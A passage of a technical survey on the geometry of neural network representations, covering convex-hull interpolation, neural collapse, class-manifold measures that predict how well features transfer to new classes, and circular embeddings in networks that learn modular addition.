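Rescaling a unit can change an input's nearest neighbour, but it cannot move a point into or out of the hull, because a weighted average of training points remains the same weighted average of them after any stretching or rotation.

However, a curved change of coordinates can turn interpolation into extrapolation, as in Bonnasse-Gahot's example, or do the reverse, as with a line that spirals inwards. If the training points cover the spiral's outer turn, new points near the centre are outside the training range along the line but inside the hull on the plane.

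The swap test cannot determine which curved coordinates are right. If we bend the autoencoder's middle layer reversibly and let the decoder undo the bend, every reconstruction and the network's accuracy stay the same, but some test images may move out of the hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the dispute, makes the milder point that much of what counts as extrapolation under the hull definition can also count as interpolation along a curved surface. One can accept this and still doubt that either label explains much.

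### Distance predicts errors better than the hull

Bonnasse-Gahot himself then argued that hull membership is the wrong thing to measure. With 2, 4 or 8 coordinates, nearly every test image was inside the hull, including those the network misclassified, so membership could not separate right answers from wrong ones. With 16 coordinates, about half were inside, so he could compare hull membership with the distance to the nearest training image.

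Images inside the hull were closer to the training set on average, but both inside and outside it, correctly classified images were closer than misclassified ones. He then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability of a correct answer from distance, hull membership and the interaction between them. Distance contributed most. Being in the hull also helped for the perceptrons trained on MNIST, but this effect was not reliable across the other networks and datasets. Distance in the full 128-unit layer showed the same pattern, and it separated correct from incorrect answers more clearly in the more accurate networks.

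The multilayer perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 were the exception, departing from this pattern for some of the distance measures. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that this supports his view, because those networks performed poorly and had not learned a representation in which distance is useful. That is plausible, because the effect also grew with accuracy elsewhere. But he offered the explanation after seeing the result, and it makes the rule less useful, since one would have to know that a network performs well before trusting its distances.

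He tried three measures: Euclidean distance, cosine distance, and Euclidean distance to the nearest training image of the correct class. The third can't flag likely errors on new inputs, because computing it requires knowing the correct class. The study did not compare distance with the network's own confidence, which requires no extra computation. The trust score of Jiang and colleagues, also based on distances, hardly improved on that confidence for convolutional networks. So distance to the training data predicts errors in small image classifiers, but it may add little to the information already in the network's output.

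### Extrapolation of a limited kind

Before Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh (2021) reported in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the convex hull of their training images. The CIFAR-10 hull is 13,621 units across at its widest, measured in pixel values, and the farthest test image is about 3,500 units from it, roughly a quarter of that width. When he shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances became orders of magnitude larger. He therefore calls the task moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set. Asking a shoe classifier to recognise liver tumours would be extrapolation outside that scope.

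In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (2022), he studied a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with only 64 units in its last hidden layer. All the test images were outside the training set's convex hull in that layer too. In the earlier paper, he had taken a similar result as evidence that the network does not interpolate on any low-dimensional surface. That conclusion is too strong because he checked the hull in the raw activations. As the two-neuron example shows, points on a curved surface can be outside the hull even when they lie between training points along the surface.

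His most useful experiment moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull. In pixel space, this visibly changed the images, and accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. In the 64-unit layer, the test images lie outside the hull, but moving them onto it did not change accuracy. Their distance from the hull in that layer therefore seems to have no effect on the decision, which counts against using hull membership to explain the network's answers.

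The distances help to explain the result. The first test image, a cat, was 0.508 from the hull and 2.546 from the nearest decision boundary, the one with "bird". The hull was nearer than any boundary for 78.3% of the test images. The nearest point of the hull is a weighted average of training images. In this layer, an average of 78% of those training images had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space.

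For the other 21.7%, a boundary was nearer than the hull, and Yousefzadeh proposes treating such images as ambiguous. One of these images, of a bird with parallel wires above and below it, was 0.3745 from the nearest boundary and 2.143 from the hull. After he erased the wires, the distances were 1.225 and 0.605. This suggests that the wires made the image unusual for the network, though it is a single example.

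A network can misclassify an image that is close to the hull of the training set. Standard adversarial attacks moved images towards the hull. The second test image was 0.845 from the hull before an attack and 0.640 from it afterwards, when the network wrongly classified it as an airplane. Judged by this distance alone, the wrong answer would have seemed more trustworthy than the right one. The altered image was easy to detect only because it lay 0.0001 from a decision boundary.

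Yousefzadeh also argues that the training data do not fix the boundaries outside the hull. He trained three copies of a 30-unit ReLU network on points in a plane, using different training procedures. All three separated the classes perfectly, but their boundaries could differ outside the hull, and differed slightly inside it. In *Over-parameterization* (2022), he proves that changing a polynomial boundary outside the hull while keeping it the same inside requires spare parameters. The proof does not show that spare parameters lead to a good boundary, and he says a good boundary also depends on the training procedure.

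*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains why a ReLU network may become more confident farther from its training data, even as its answer becomes less justified. The network computes its scores from flat pieces joined together, and training places the joints where there are data. Beyond the data, the outermost pieces continue forever, so a score that is rising at the edge of the data can keep rising. This is a reason for distance to matter that does not depend on the exact position of the hull.

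### Language models and image generators

All these networks were small by current standards, and their test images came from the same sources as their training images, so the studies provide little evidence about out-of-distribution data or large language models. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the claim that learning "always amounts to extrapolation" to LLMs, although Balestriero and colleagues had tested only images and simulated points.

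Nobody seems to have checked whether new inputs fall in the hull of a large language model's training data. In the full activations, they would almost certainly fall outside it. For a layer of 4,096 units, a common width, the formula above requires 2²⁰³⁶ training points for a new input to fall inside, and even that is too few for points in a ball. Checking would be informative only in a reduced space that passed a test like Bonnasse-Gahot's swap test. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) uses the hull to explain what out-of-distribution means, but describes computing it as impractical for large problems with many dimensions.

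A related experiment on language models suggests that placing an input between familiar points guarantees little about the output. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters on blends of two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. If a model simply interpolated, its probability of answering "yes" for a blend of two objects would lie between its probabilities for the two objects. On average, in 20% of cases the probability for some blend fell outside that range by more than 0.05, even though all blends are by definition in the hull of the two embeddings.

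Other recent work applies the hull to the settings of a task instead of the activations. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models will fail catastrophically when asked to generate scientific data for combinations of settings outside the hull of their training examples. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that failure generally starts at the hull's edge. It studies diffusion models, a kind of image generator, trained to draw objects of a requested size. Size is the only setting, so the hull is just the range of sizes in the training data.

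| Radii in training (pixels) | Radii drawn successfully |
|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 5 to 18 |
| 5 to 20 | 3 to 24 |
| 11 to 26 | 7 to at least 32 |

Each model succeeded some way beyond its training range, and the limits shifted when the range did, though each row of the table comes from a single training run. Results were worse for counting: models trained to draw 2 to 7 objects drew the right number in 52.5% of attempts outside that range, and one of the three runs failed on every number outside it except 0. How far a model can go beyond its data seems to depend on the skill, which cannot be determined from the convex hull of the training data.

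Some researchers now define extrapolation in terms of distance. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) examines how badly models of a given kind that fit the training data perfectly could do on a text at most a distance δ from that data. This uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. Extrapolation becomes a matter of degree, consistent with Bonnasse-Gahot's results, but researchers still have to choose how to measure distance. In the representation learned by the thick-pen network, for example, an 8 written with a thin pen might lie right beside the training 3s, so the network's answer would be wrong even though the distance to the training data was small.

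## Tight class clusters and failure on new classes

Besides measuring the distance from a single input to its nearest training image, researchers measure whole classes: how tightly the images of a class cluster in the penultimate layer, how far apart the clusters are, and how many dimensions each one fills. The points of a class form its class manifold, and their average is its class mean. Classifiers with tight, well-separated clusters usually do well on new images of the classes they were trained on. But among networks of similar accuracy, those with the most compressed clusters tend to be less useful for classes that were not in the training data.

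### How classes collapse onto their means

A classifier often labels every training image correctly long before its developers stop training it, and the remaining training makes it more certain of its answers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the penultimate layer during this period, using three kinds of convolutional network and seven image datasets. They found that the classes move towards a simple, symmetrical arrangement, and called the process neural collapse. Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models repeatedly trained on their own output.

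Let *h* be the representation of an image, μ_c the mean for class *c*, and μ_G the mean over all the training images. The centred class mean is *m*_c = μ_c − μ_G. With *C* classes, four things happen as training continues:

- The training images of each class converge on their class mean, so the covariance within classes, the average of (*h* − μ_c)(*h* − μ_c)ᵀ, approaches 0.
- The centred means approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(*C* − 1).
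- The readout weights *w*_c become proportional to the centred means *m*_c, with the same factor for every class.
- The class with the highest score *w*_c·*h* + *b*_c becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖*h* − μ_c‖.

The value of the cosine follows from the centring. If every class has the same number of training images, the centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. When there are *C* classes, each mean has length *r* and each pair is separated by the same angle θ, that squared length is *Cr*² + *C*(*C* − 1)*r*² cos θ. It is zero only if cos θ = −1/(*C* − 1). For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, so the angle is about 96.4°. For three classes the angle is 120°, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is just over 90°. Ten such means span nine dimensions, however many units the layer has.

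The nearest-mean rule takes one more step. Writing *g* for *h* − μ_G, the squared distance from an image to a class mean is

‖*g* − *m*_c‖² = ‖*g*‖² − 2*g*·*m*_c + ‖*m*_c‖².

The term ‖*g*‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖*m*_c‖² if the means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest *g*·*m*_c. The readout ranks the classes in the same order if *w*_c = α*m*_c, with α positive, and *b*_c = β − α*m*_c·μ_G, because each score is then α*g*·*m*_c + β. Papyan and colleagues proved that the best readout for a squared-error loss has this form once the images have collapsed onto equally long, equally spaced means. They proved a similar result for the cross-entropy loss they used in training.

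The equal lengths are essential. Suppose two centred means are (2, 0) and (3, 2), and the readout weights equal them. An image at the first mean would score 4 for its own class and 6 for the other, so the readout would assign it to the more distant class.

The digit classifier from the first section has not collapsed. Its three regions meet at angles of 135°, 135° and 90°. After a complete collapse, each angle would be 120°, and we could accurately explain an answer by saying that the scan was closer to the average 3 than to the average 5 or 8. Papyan and colleagues checked this nearest-mean rule on test images and found that the share on which it disagreed with the readout fell towards zero during training. The rule therefore passes the prediction test for familiar kinds of image, but it explains only the last step.

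Collapse also weakens the objection that distances depend on arbitrary scales. Rescaling a single unit would break the match between the readout weights and the class means, so training leads to particular scales even though the network could behave the same way with others.

### Training images and new images

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves generalization. They compared each network's test accuracy when it first reached 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet) with its test accuracy at the end of training. Test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 cases, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions included two of the three ImageNet networks, one of which fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. The researchers had also chosen each network's learning rate for its test accuracy at the end of training, which favours the later figure. These results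 are weak evidence that collapse itself improves accuracy.

Images that the network has not seen do not collapse in the same way. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse by the ratio

average of ‖*h* − μ_c‖² / average of ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²,

which is zero when every image is on its class mean. They calculated it separately for training and test images, using five datasets and several architectures. For the training images it usually came close to zero. For the test images it never became negligible, and it was much larger than for the training images.

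The two ratios can even move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. They concluded that collapse mainly describes how a network fits its training data. Complete collapse of new images onto their correct class means is too much to expect, since a network trained on ten images would then provide the best possible classifier.

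### Predicting accuracy from class geometry

Researchers linked compression to accuracy before anyone described neural collapse. Ansuini and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last layer tended to have higher test accuracy. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an established result for data like the training data, but reports nearly the opposite for new classes.

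For a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to predict how well trained networks generalize. Entrants had to estimate the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, without seeing any test data. The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), who described their method in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. One of their measures was the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class with its distance from other classes:

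DB = (1/*C*) Σᵢ max over *j* ≠ *i* of (*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ) / *M*ᵢⱼ.

Here *S*ᵢ is the typical distance of images in class *i* from their mean, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the means of classes *i* and *j*. If two classes have spreads of 1 and 2 and their means are 6 apart, the ratio is 0.5. A lower index means tighter, better-separated classes. Because the index is a ratio, it can be compared between networks whose activations have different overall scales.

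Natekar and Sharma got their best scores on the public tasks from middle and deeper layers before the penultimate one. They suggested that the penultimate layer may look consistent whether or not a network generalizes, as one would expect if training images collapse there anyway. For another measure, they blended pairs of training images from the same class and counted how often the network gave the blend a different label. This is a small test of prediction, because the network has never seen the blends. Both measures did well in the competition, but the test data there resembled the training data.

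*Intraclass clustering* (2021) suggests that tighter class clusters are not always better. It measured how far images of the same class form distinct groups, as sports cars and vans might within a class of cars. Networks with more of this clustering generalized better, and these measures predicted generalization much better overall than measures of sharpness, meaning how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change. In the house-number networks described earlier, by contrast, accuracy rose after researchers removed the difference between light and dark backgrounds that had split each digit's images into two groups. Whether groups inside a class help presumably depends on whether they reflect something useful.

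### A bound based on dimension

In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain mathematically why low dimension and good generalization go together. An embedding is another name for a representation. In simplified form, their bound for layer *k* is

*R* ≲ *R*ₙ + *L*ₖ[*C*ₖ*n*^(−1/(*d*ₖ + ε)) + *D*ₖ√(log(*L*/δ)/*n*)].

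*R* is the expected loss on new data, *R*ₙ is the average loss on *n* examples, and *d*ₖ is the intrinsic dimension of the layer. The factor *L*ₖ reflects how strongly a small change in the representation can affect the loss, *D*ₖ is the width of the region that the representations occupy, and *C*ₖ is a constant that depends on the data. *L* without a subscript is the number of layers, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and ε is any small positive number. The full theorem also has a term for label noise and lost information, and part of that term does not shrink with more data.

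The dimension matters because a sample's coverage of a high-dimensional cloud improves slowly as the sample grows. Ignoring ε, halving *n*^(−1/*d*) takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, or about 32 times as many for five dimensions and 1,024 times for ten.

The theorem is a problematic explanation of generalization from training data because it treats the network as fixed, so the *n* examples must have played no part in training it. For such examples and a bounded loss, the standard Hoeffding's inequality already guarantees an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, whatever the dimension. In the experiments, however, Yu and colleagues measured the gap from the training loss, which the theorem does not strictly cover.

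The experiments are still useful as observations. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classes with a lower intrinsic dimension in the final layer had smaller generalization gaps. Among larger pretrained vision and language models, lower dimension was also associated with higher test accuracy.

Yu and colleagues then changed the dimension directly by reducing one layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. The intrinsic dimension fell, but the generalization gap did not shrink consistently. They attribute this to a simultaneous rise in an upper limit on the network's sensitivity to small changes. Because narrowing the layer both lowered the dimension and raised this limit, the experiment could not separate their effects. Still, it shows that forcing a representation into fewer dimensions does not reliably improve generalization.

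### Measuring how hard classes are to separate

Chou and colleagues started from a measure of separability. Suppose we project two class manifolds from a layer of 512 units onto randomly chosen directions, keeping fewer and fewer dimensions. Eventually a flat boundary will no longer reliably separate them. The critical dimension, *N*_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable with a probability of at least one half. A low value means the classes are easy to separate.

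To analyse *N*_crit, the method finds the points that matter most for separating the classes under many random projections, called anchor points. They resemble the support vectors that fix the boundary in a support vector machine, and they may be weighted averages of real images. For each class, the method then treats the average anchor point as the centre and the variation around it as the spread. This gives three measures:

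- The effective dimension, *D*_eff, is the number of dimensions that the relevant spread fills.
- The effective radius, *R*_eff, is the size of that spread relative to the centres.
- The effective utility, Ψ_eff, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when classes are compressed more than their separation requires.

For *P* classes, the formula that joins them is

*N*_crit = *P* *D*_eff / [Ψ_eff(1 + 1/*R*_eff²)].

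With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, *N*_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the radius to 0.5 would lower *N*_crit to 4.4 if the utility stayed at 0.9. But if the utility also fell to 0.36, *N*_crit would still be about 11, so the classes would be smaller but no easier to separate.

This is why utility can detect excessive compression. As a class shrinks to a point, 1/*R*_eff² grows without limit, but *N*_crit stays above zero because even single points need some room to be separable. The utility therefore approaches zero.

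By this formula, lower dimension makes known classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues tested whether it does the same for unfamiliar classes.

### Networks with similar accuracy and different uses

Chou and colleagues trained ResNet, VGG, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet networks on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and each of two optimisers, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starts. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy.

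They then used linear probes to test how well each network's features worked for new classes. They froze all the layers up to the penultimate one, replaced the readout with a new linear classifier, and trained it on labelled images from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. They scored each network by the probe's accuracy on further CIFAR-100 images. They repeated the test for some networks with ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

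A low score means that a linear classifier cannot easily separate the new classes using the penultimate layer. Earlier layers may still contain the information needed to separate them, and a nonlinear classifier might recover more of it. The original network never assigns inputs to the new classes, so the probe measures how reusable its representations are and does not explain any of its decisions.

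Networks with nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 could have very different scores on the new classes. Higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 images were associated with higher probe accuracy in all the architectures. The two measures predicted probe accuracy about as well when computed on training images as on test images. CIFAR-10 test accuracy and simpler statistics, such as the share of active units, were weak and inconsistent predictors. The neural collapse ratio was less reliable than effective dimension.

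This comparison puts ordinary accuracy at a disadvantage, because Chou and colleagues chose networks with similar accuracies. Accuracy might predict much more in a group that included poor classifiers. The rule also needs this restriction, because networks with random weights have class manifolds of very high dimension but generalize poorly.

The participation ratio, a much simpler measure of dimension, was also a strong predictor. If λᵢ is the variance of a class along its *i*th principal direction, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and is close to 1 if nearly all the variance is along one direction. The ratio doesn't depend on the boundaries between classes, so its success suggests that the amount of variation left inside a class may matter more than the details of the anchor-point theory.

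The geometric rule does not cover every kind of out-of-distribution data. When Chou and colleagues added noise or fog to CIFAR-10 images, or changed their brightness, the classes stayed the same and the original network could label the corrupted images without a probe. Ordinary test accuracy was then the best predictor, though not in every case.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

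Pretrained image classifiers often come with more than one set of weights for the same architecture, and the usual advice is to choose the set with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues tested this advice on 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with two versions of its weights, the second more accurate on ImageNet than the first.

Their own rule was to choose the version with the higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images. They made a prediction only if both measures favoured the same version by more than the combined standard errors. To check it, they trained linear probes on nine other datasets, covering pets, flowers, food, wild species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions. Three of the pairs show the range of results:

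| Network and version | *D*_eff | Ψ_eff | ImageNet | Flowers | Aircraft | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_Y 8GF, first | 10.32 | 0.926 | 79.34% | 88.23% | 44.32% | 92.40% |
| RegNet_Y 8GF, second | 8.61 | 0.903 | 81.68% | 85.10% | 28.30% | 93.15% |
| WideResNet-50, first | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.47% | 81.14% | 27.64% | 92.02% |
| WideResNet-50, second | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.60% | 82.29% | 28.03% | 93.20% |
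| ViT-H/14, first | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.71% | 99.64% | 46.91% | 96.33% |
| ViT-H/14, second | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.55% | 99.64% | 55.17% | 96.73% |

The second RegNet classifies ImageNet better than the first, but its probe is 16 points worse on aircraft. Its lower dimension and utility correctly predicted the worse result on aircraft.

Overall, the geometric rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while Chou and colleagues give 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. They write that the rule made predictions for 15 architectures, favouring the first version for 14 and the second for one. But their table lists 14 architectures, with the first version favoured for 13. The count in the table is the one that fits the total, since 14 architectures and nine datasets make 126 comparisons. The individual results in the table also add up to 92 correct predictions.

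The 37% seems to cover all 20 architectures, since it matches 67 out of 180 comparisons. On the same 126 comparisons as the geometric rule, ImageNet accuracy picks the better version 40 times (32%), with one tie, which makes the geometric rule look even better.

Always choosing the first version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), only seven fewer than the rule. That difference comes entirely from WideResNet-50, the only one of the 14 architectures for which the rule chose the second version. Eight of the architectures also belong to the RegNet family, and networks with similar designs and training methods are not independent tests. The result is good evidence against choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that these two measures can distinguish good weights from bad ones in a more varied collection.

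Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time. Some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility, so the experiment does not identify one quantity as the cause.

The rule failed most clearly on two large vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. It was right on only one of nine datasets for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16, but on seven of nine for the smaller ViT-B/16. The names of the large models' weights indicate that the first version of each learned only a linear readout for ImageNet, while the second adapted the whole network. This difference is more basic than one between two recipes for training the same network. It may partly explain the failures, but three transformers are too few to tell.

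### Why compression can help and harm

The findings are consistent if we consider known and new classes separately. A classifier can recognise a car without distinguishing vans from sports cars. Removing that difference from its representation makes the cluster of cars tighter and can make cars easier to separate from other classes. But a new task that requires telling vans from sports cars depends on the information the network has removed.

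Hui and colleagues give an extreme example in which a network learns only to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and every image, including new ones, collapses onto one of two points. A new readout for the original ten classes can assign only one label to each point. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, even if the network separates the two groups perfectly.

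Hui and colleagues also ran a realistic version of the experiment, in which a ResNet18 learned to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of the network at different stages of training, then retrained each copy to recognise the eight kinds separately. The more tightly the training images had collapsed in a copy, the lower its accuracy after retraining. The same happened with MNIST networks that first learned to separate odd digits from even ones.

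This failure can also occur when the new classes are not subdivisions of the old ones. A network that sorts 3s, 5s and 8s does not need many of the features of a 1 or a 7. If it keeps only the two dimensions that distinguish its three classes, a probe can tell a 1 from a 7 only by how much each resembles a 3, a 5 or an 8.

The ImageNet results also suggest that the similarity between old and new classes matters. The geometric rule was right for all 14 architectures on food and for 13 on flowers, but for only four on pets. On pets, choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the better version for 11 of the 14. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so classifying pets requires many of the distinctions the networks had already learned. This explanation was devised after the results were known and would need a new test.

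Training on more classes may also make collapse less harmful. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Galanti and colleagues, which found that collapse could extend to new images and even new classes if training included enough classes with many examples of each. A network trained to separate many kinds of object can discard fewer of the differences between them.

Retraining the whole network can reverse the loss. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers and cars instead of training only a probe, both versions of the weights eventually reached similar accuracy, though the first version sometimes learned faster at the start. Compression therefore matters most to someone who plans to leave the pretrained layers unchanged.

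### What would show that compression is the cause

Chou and colleagues did not run an intervention test and leave causal mechanisms to future work. Their CIFAR-10 networks differed in learning rate, weight decay and optimiser. Any of these could reduce the dimension of the class manifolds and separately make the features less useful for new classes. The two versions of the ImageNet weights differ in even more ways, some of them undocumented. Hui and colleagues' saved copies have a similar problem, because those with more collapse had generally trained for longer.

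The evidence closest to an intervention comes from Zhu and colleagues (2023), cited by Chou and colleagues. They found that encouraging a network to learn diverse, uncorrelated features improved its performance on out-of-distribution images and videos. This supports the causal account, but changing the training affects the whole network, so the improvement need not come from the shape of the class manifolds.

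A better test would keep the architecture, data and training schedule the same and vary only the strength of a penalty for low effective dimension. If compression is the cause, then among networks that remain equally accurate on the old classes, those with higher effective dimension should have higher probe accuracy on new classes. The penalty would have to preserve real differences between images, because adding random noise to the activations would also raise the dimension but make the classes harder to tell apart.

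## The circle in networks that learn modular addition

A shape in a network's representations is easier to interpret when we already know what the network has to compute, as we do with modular addition. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. For any modulus *p*, one adds two numbers between 0 and *p* − 1 and subtracts *p* if the total is *p* or more. There are only *p*² possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

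The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. It turns each symbol into an embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. A regular order among the embeddings is therefore a sign that the network has learned something about the numbers.

### Memorizing first and generalizing later

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a small network can answer all its training questions correctly while doing badly on new ones, then learn to answer the new ones after much more training. This delayed generalization is known as grokking. In a typical example from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 addition questions modulo 113. It soon answered all the training questions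 correctly, but its accuracy on the others approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The likely reason is that a network with enough weights can quickly store the training answers one by one. A general method takes longer to form but needs smaller weights, so weight decay keeps pushing the network towards it even after the network gets every training answer right. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without weight decay or another form of regularization, and weaker weight decay made the delay longer. The delay disappeared when they supplied enough training data.

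Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, had already linked generalization to the arrangement of the embeddings. Their simplest network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the total to a decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose this network has learned the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, and its embeddings satisfy

*E*₅ + *E*₉ = *E*₆ + *E*₈.

The decoder then receives the same total for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so it outputs 14 even if 5 + 9 was not in the training data. The embeddings of these four numbers form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues predicted the network's accuracy from the embeddings, and their predictions agreed well with its actual accuracy.

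They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with embeddings of 256 activations. While the network had only memorized its training answers, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure in the embeddings. When it reached perfect accuracy on new questions, PCA showed the embeddings arranged in a circle. Liu and colleagues point out that no reduction method is guaranteed to find a structure, so the earlier plots do not prove that there was none. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the directions that PCA found after training, part of the structure was already visible.

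The parallelogram argument does not apply directly to a circle, because two different pairs of points on a circle have the same vector sum only if each pair lies at opposite ends of a diameter, and the sum is then zero. We need another explanation of how the network gets from the circle to the answer.

### Where the circle comes from

In these networks, two directions in embedding space typically hold the coordinates

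*E*ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*.

The whole number *k*, the frequency, is how many places the point moves around the circle when *a* increases by 1. With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face. Over all *p* numbers, the two coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. If no other pattern in the embeddings varies as much, PCA finds the plane of these two coordinates first, and the plot is a circle. Most of these networks learn several circles with different frequencies, and later pairs of components show the others.

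Numbers next to each other on a circle need not be consecutive. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 17, the number 7 is at position 7 × 17 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59, so the numbers next to 0 are 7 and 52. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training leads to circles at all.

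### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network used its circles. They concluded that it adds the angles of the two inputs, using the identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct answer. With *w* = 30°, the numbers 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°. Their angles add to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

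The network relied on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. On a single circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 99.8% as high as the right one, because cos(2π/113) is 0.998. All five scores reach their maximum together only at the right answer.

The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the already tiny loss by 70%. They also found that the network depends on a small part of its representation space. When they projected the activations of the 512-unit hidden layer onto the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss fell by half. When they instead removed these ten directions, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113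 answers as equally likely.

The researchers applied similar removals to copies of the network saved during training. They found that the five frequencies began to support correct answers long before accuracy on new questions rose. Accuracy rose when the network lost its memorized answers. But the researchers had to know which frequencies the finished network used, so they could not have predicted when it would generalize.

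### Adding vectors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can use the circle either by adding angles, which they called the Clock, or by another method, which they called the Pizza. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on 80% of the questions modulo 59. The two kinds differed in attention, the step that combines information from the two inputs. Model B had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the inputs, so it could multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, as the Clock requires. Model A had constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings. Both models learned circles and answered the questions correctly.

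The Pizza method starts from the sum of the two embeddings. The standard identities for adding two cosines or two sines give

*E*ₐ + *E*_b = (cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*)
= 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The last bracket is a vector of length 1, so the length of the sum is 2|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which depends only on the difference between the inputs. On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30°. Inputs 1 apart give a length of 2 cos 15°, or 1.93, and inputs 6 apart give 2 cos 90°, which is 0.

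| Inputs | Answer modulo 12 | Difference | Direction of the sum | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 45° | 1.93 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 5 | 225° | 0.52 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 6 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 6 | None | 0 |

The three pairs whose answer is 3 lie on one line through the centre, but not all on the same side of it. Each answer has its own line, and the area closest to that line forms two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. To find the answer, the network has to double the angle of the sum, which turns both 45° and 225° into 90°, the position of 3.

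ReLUs can do the doubling approximately without multiplying the inputs. Two of them can produce an absolute value, and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| roughly follows cos 2*t*. The resulting score for answer *c* is

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)
Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

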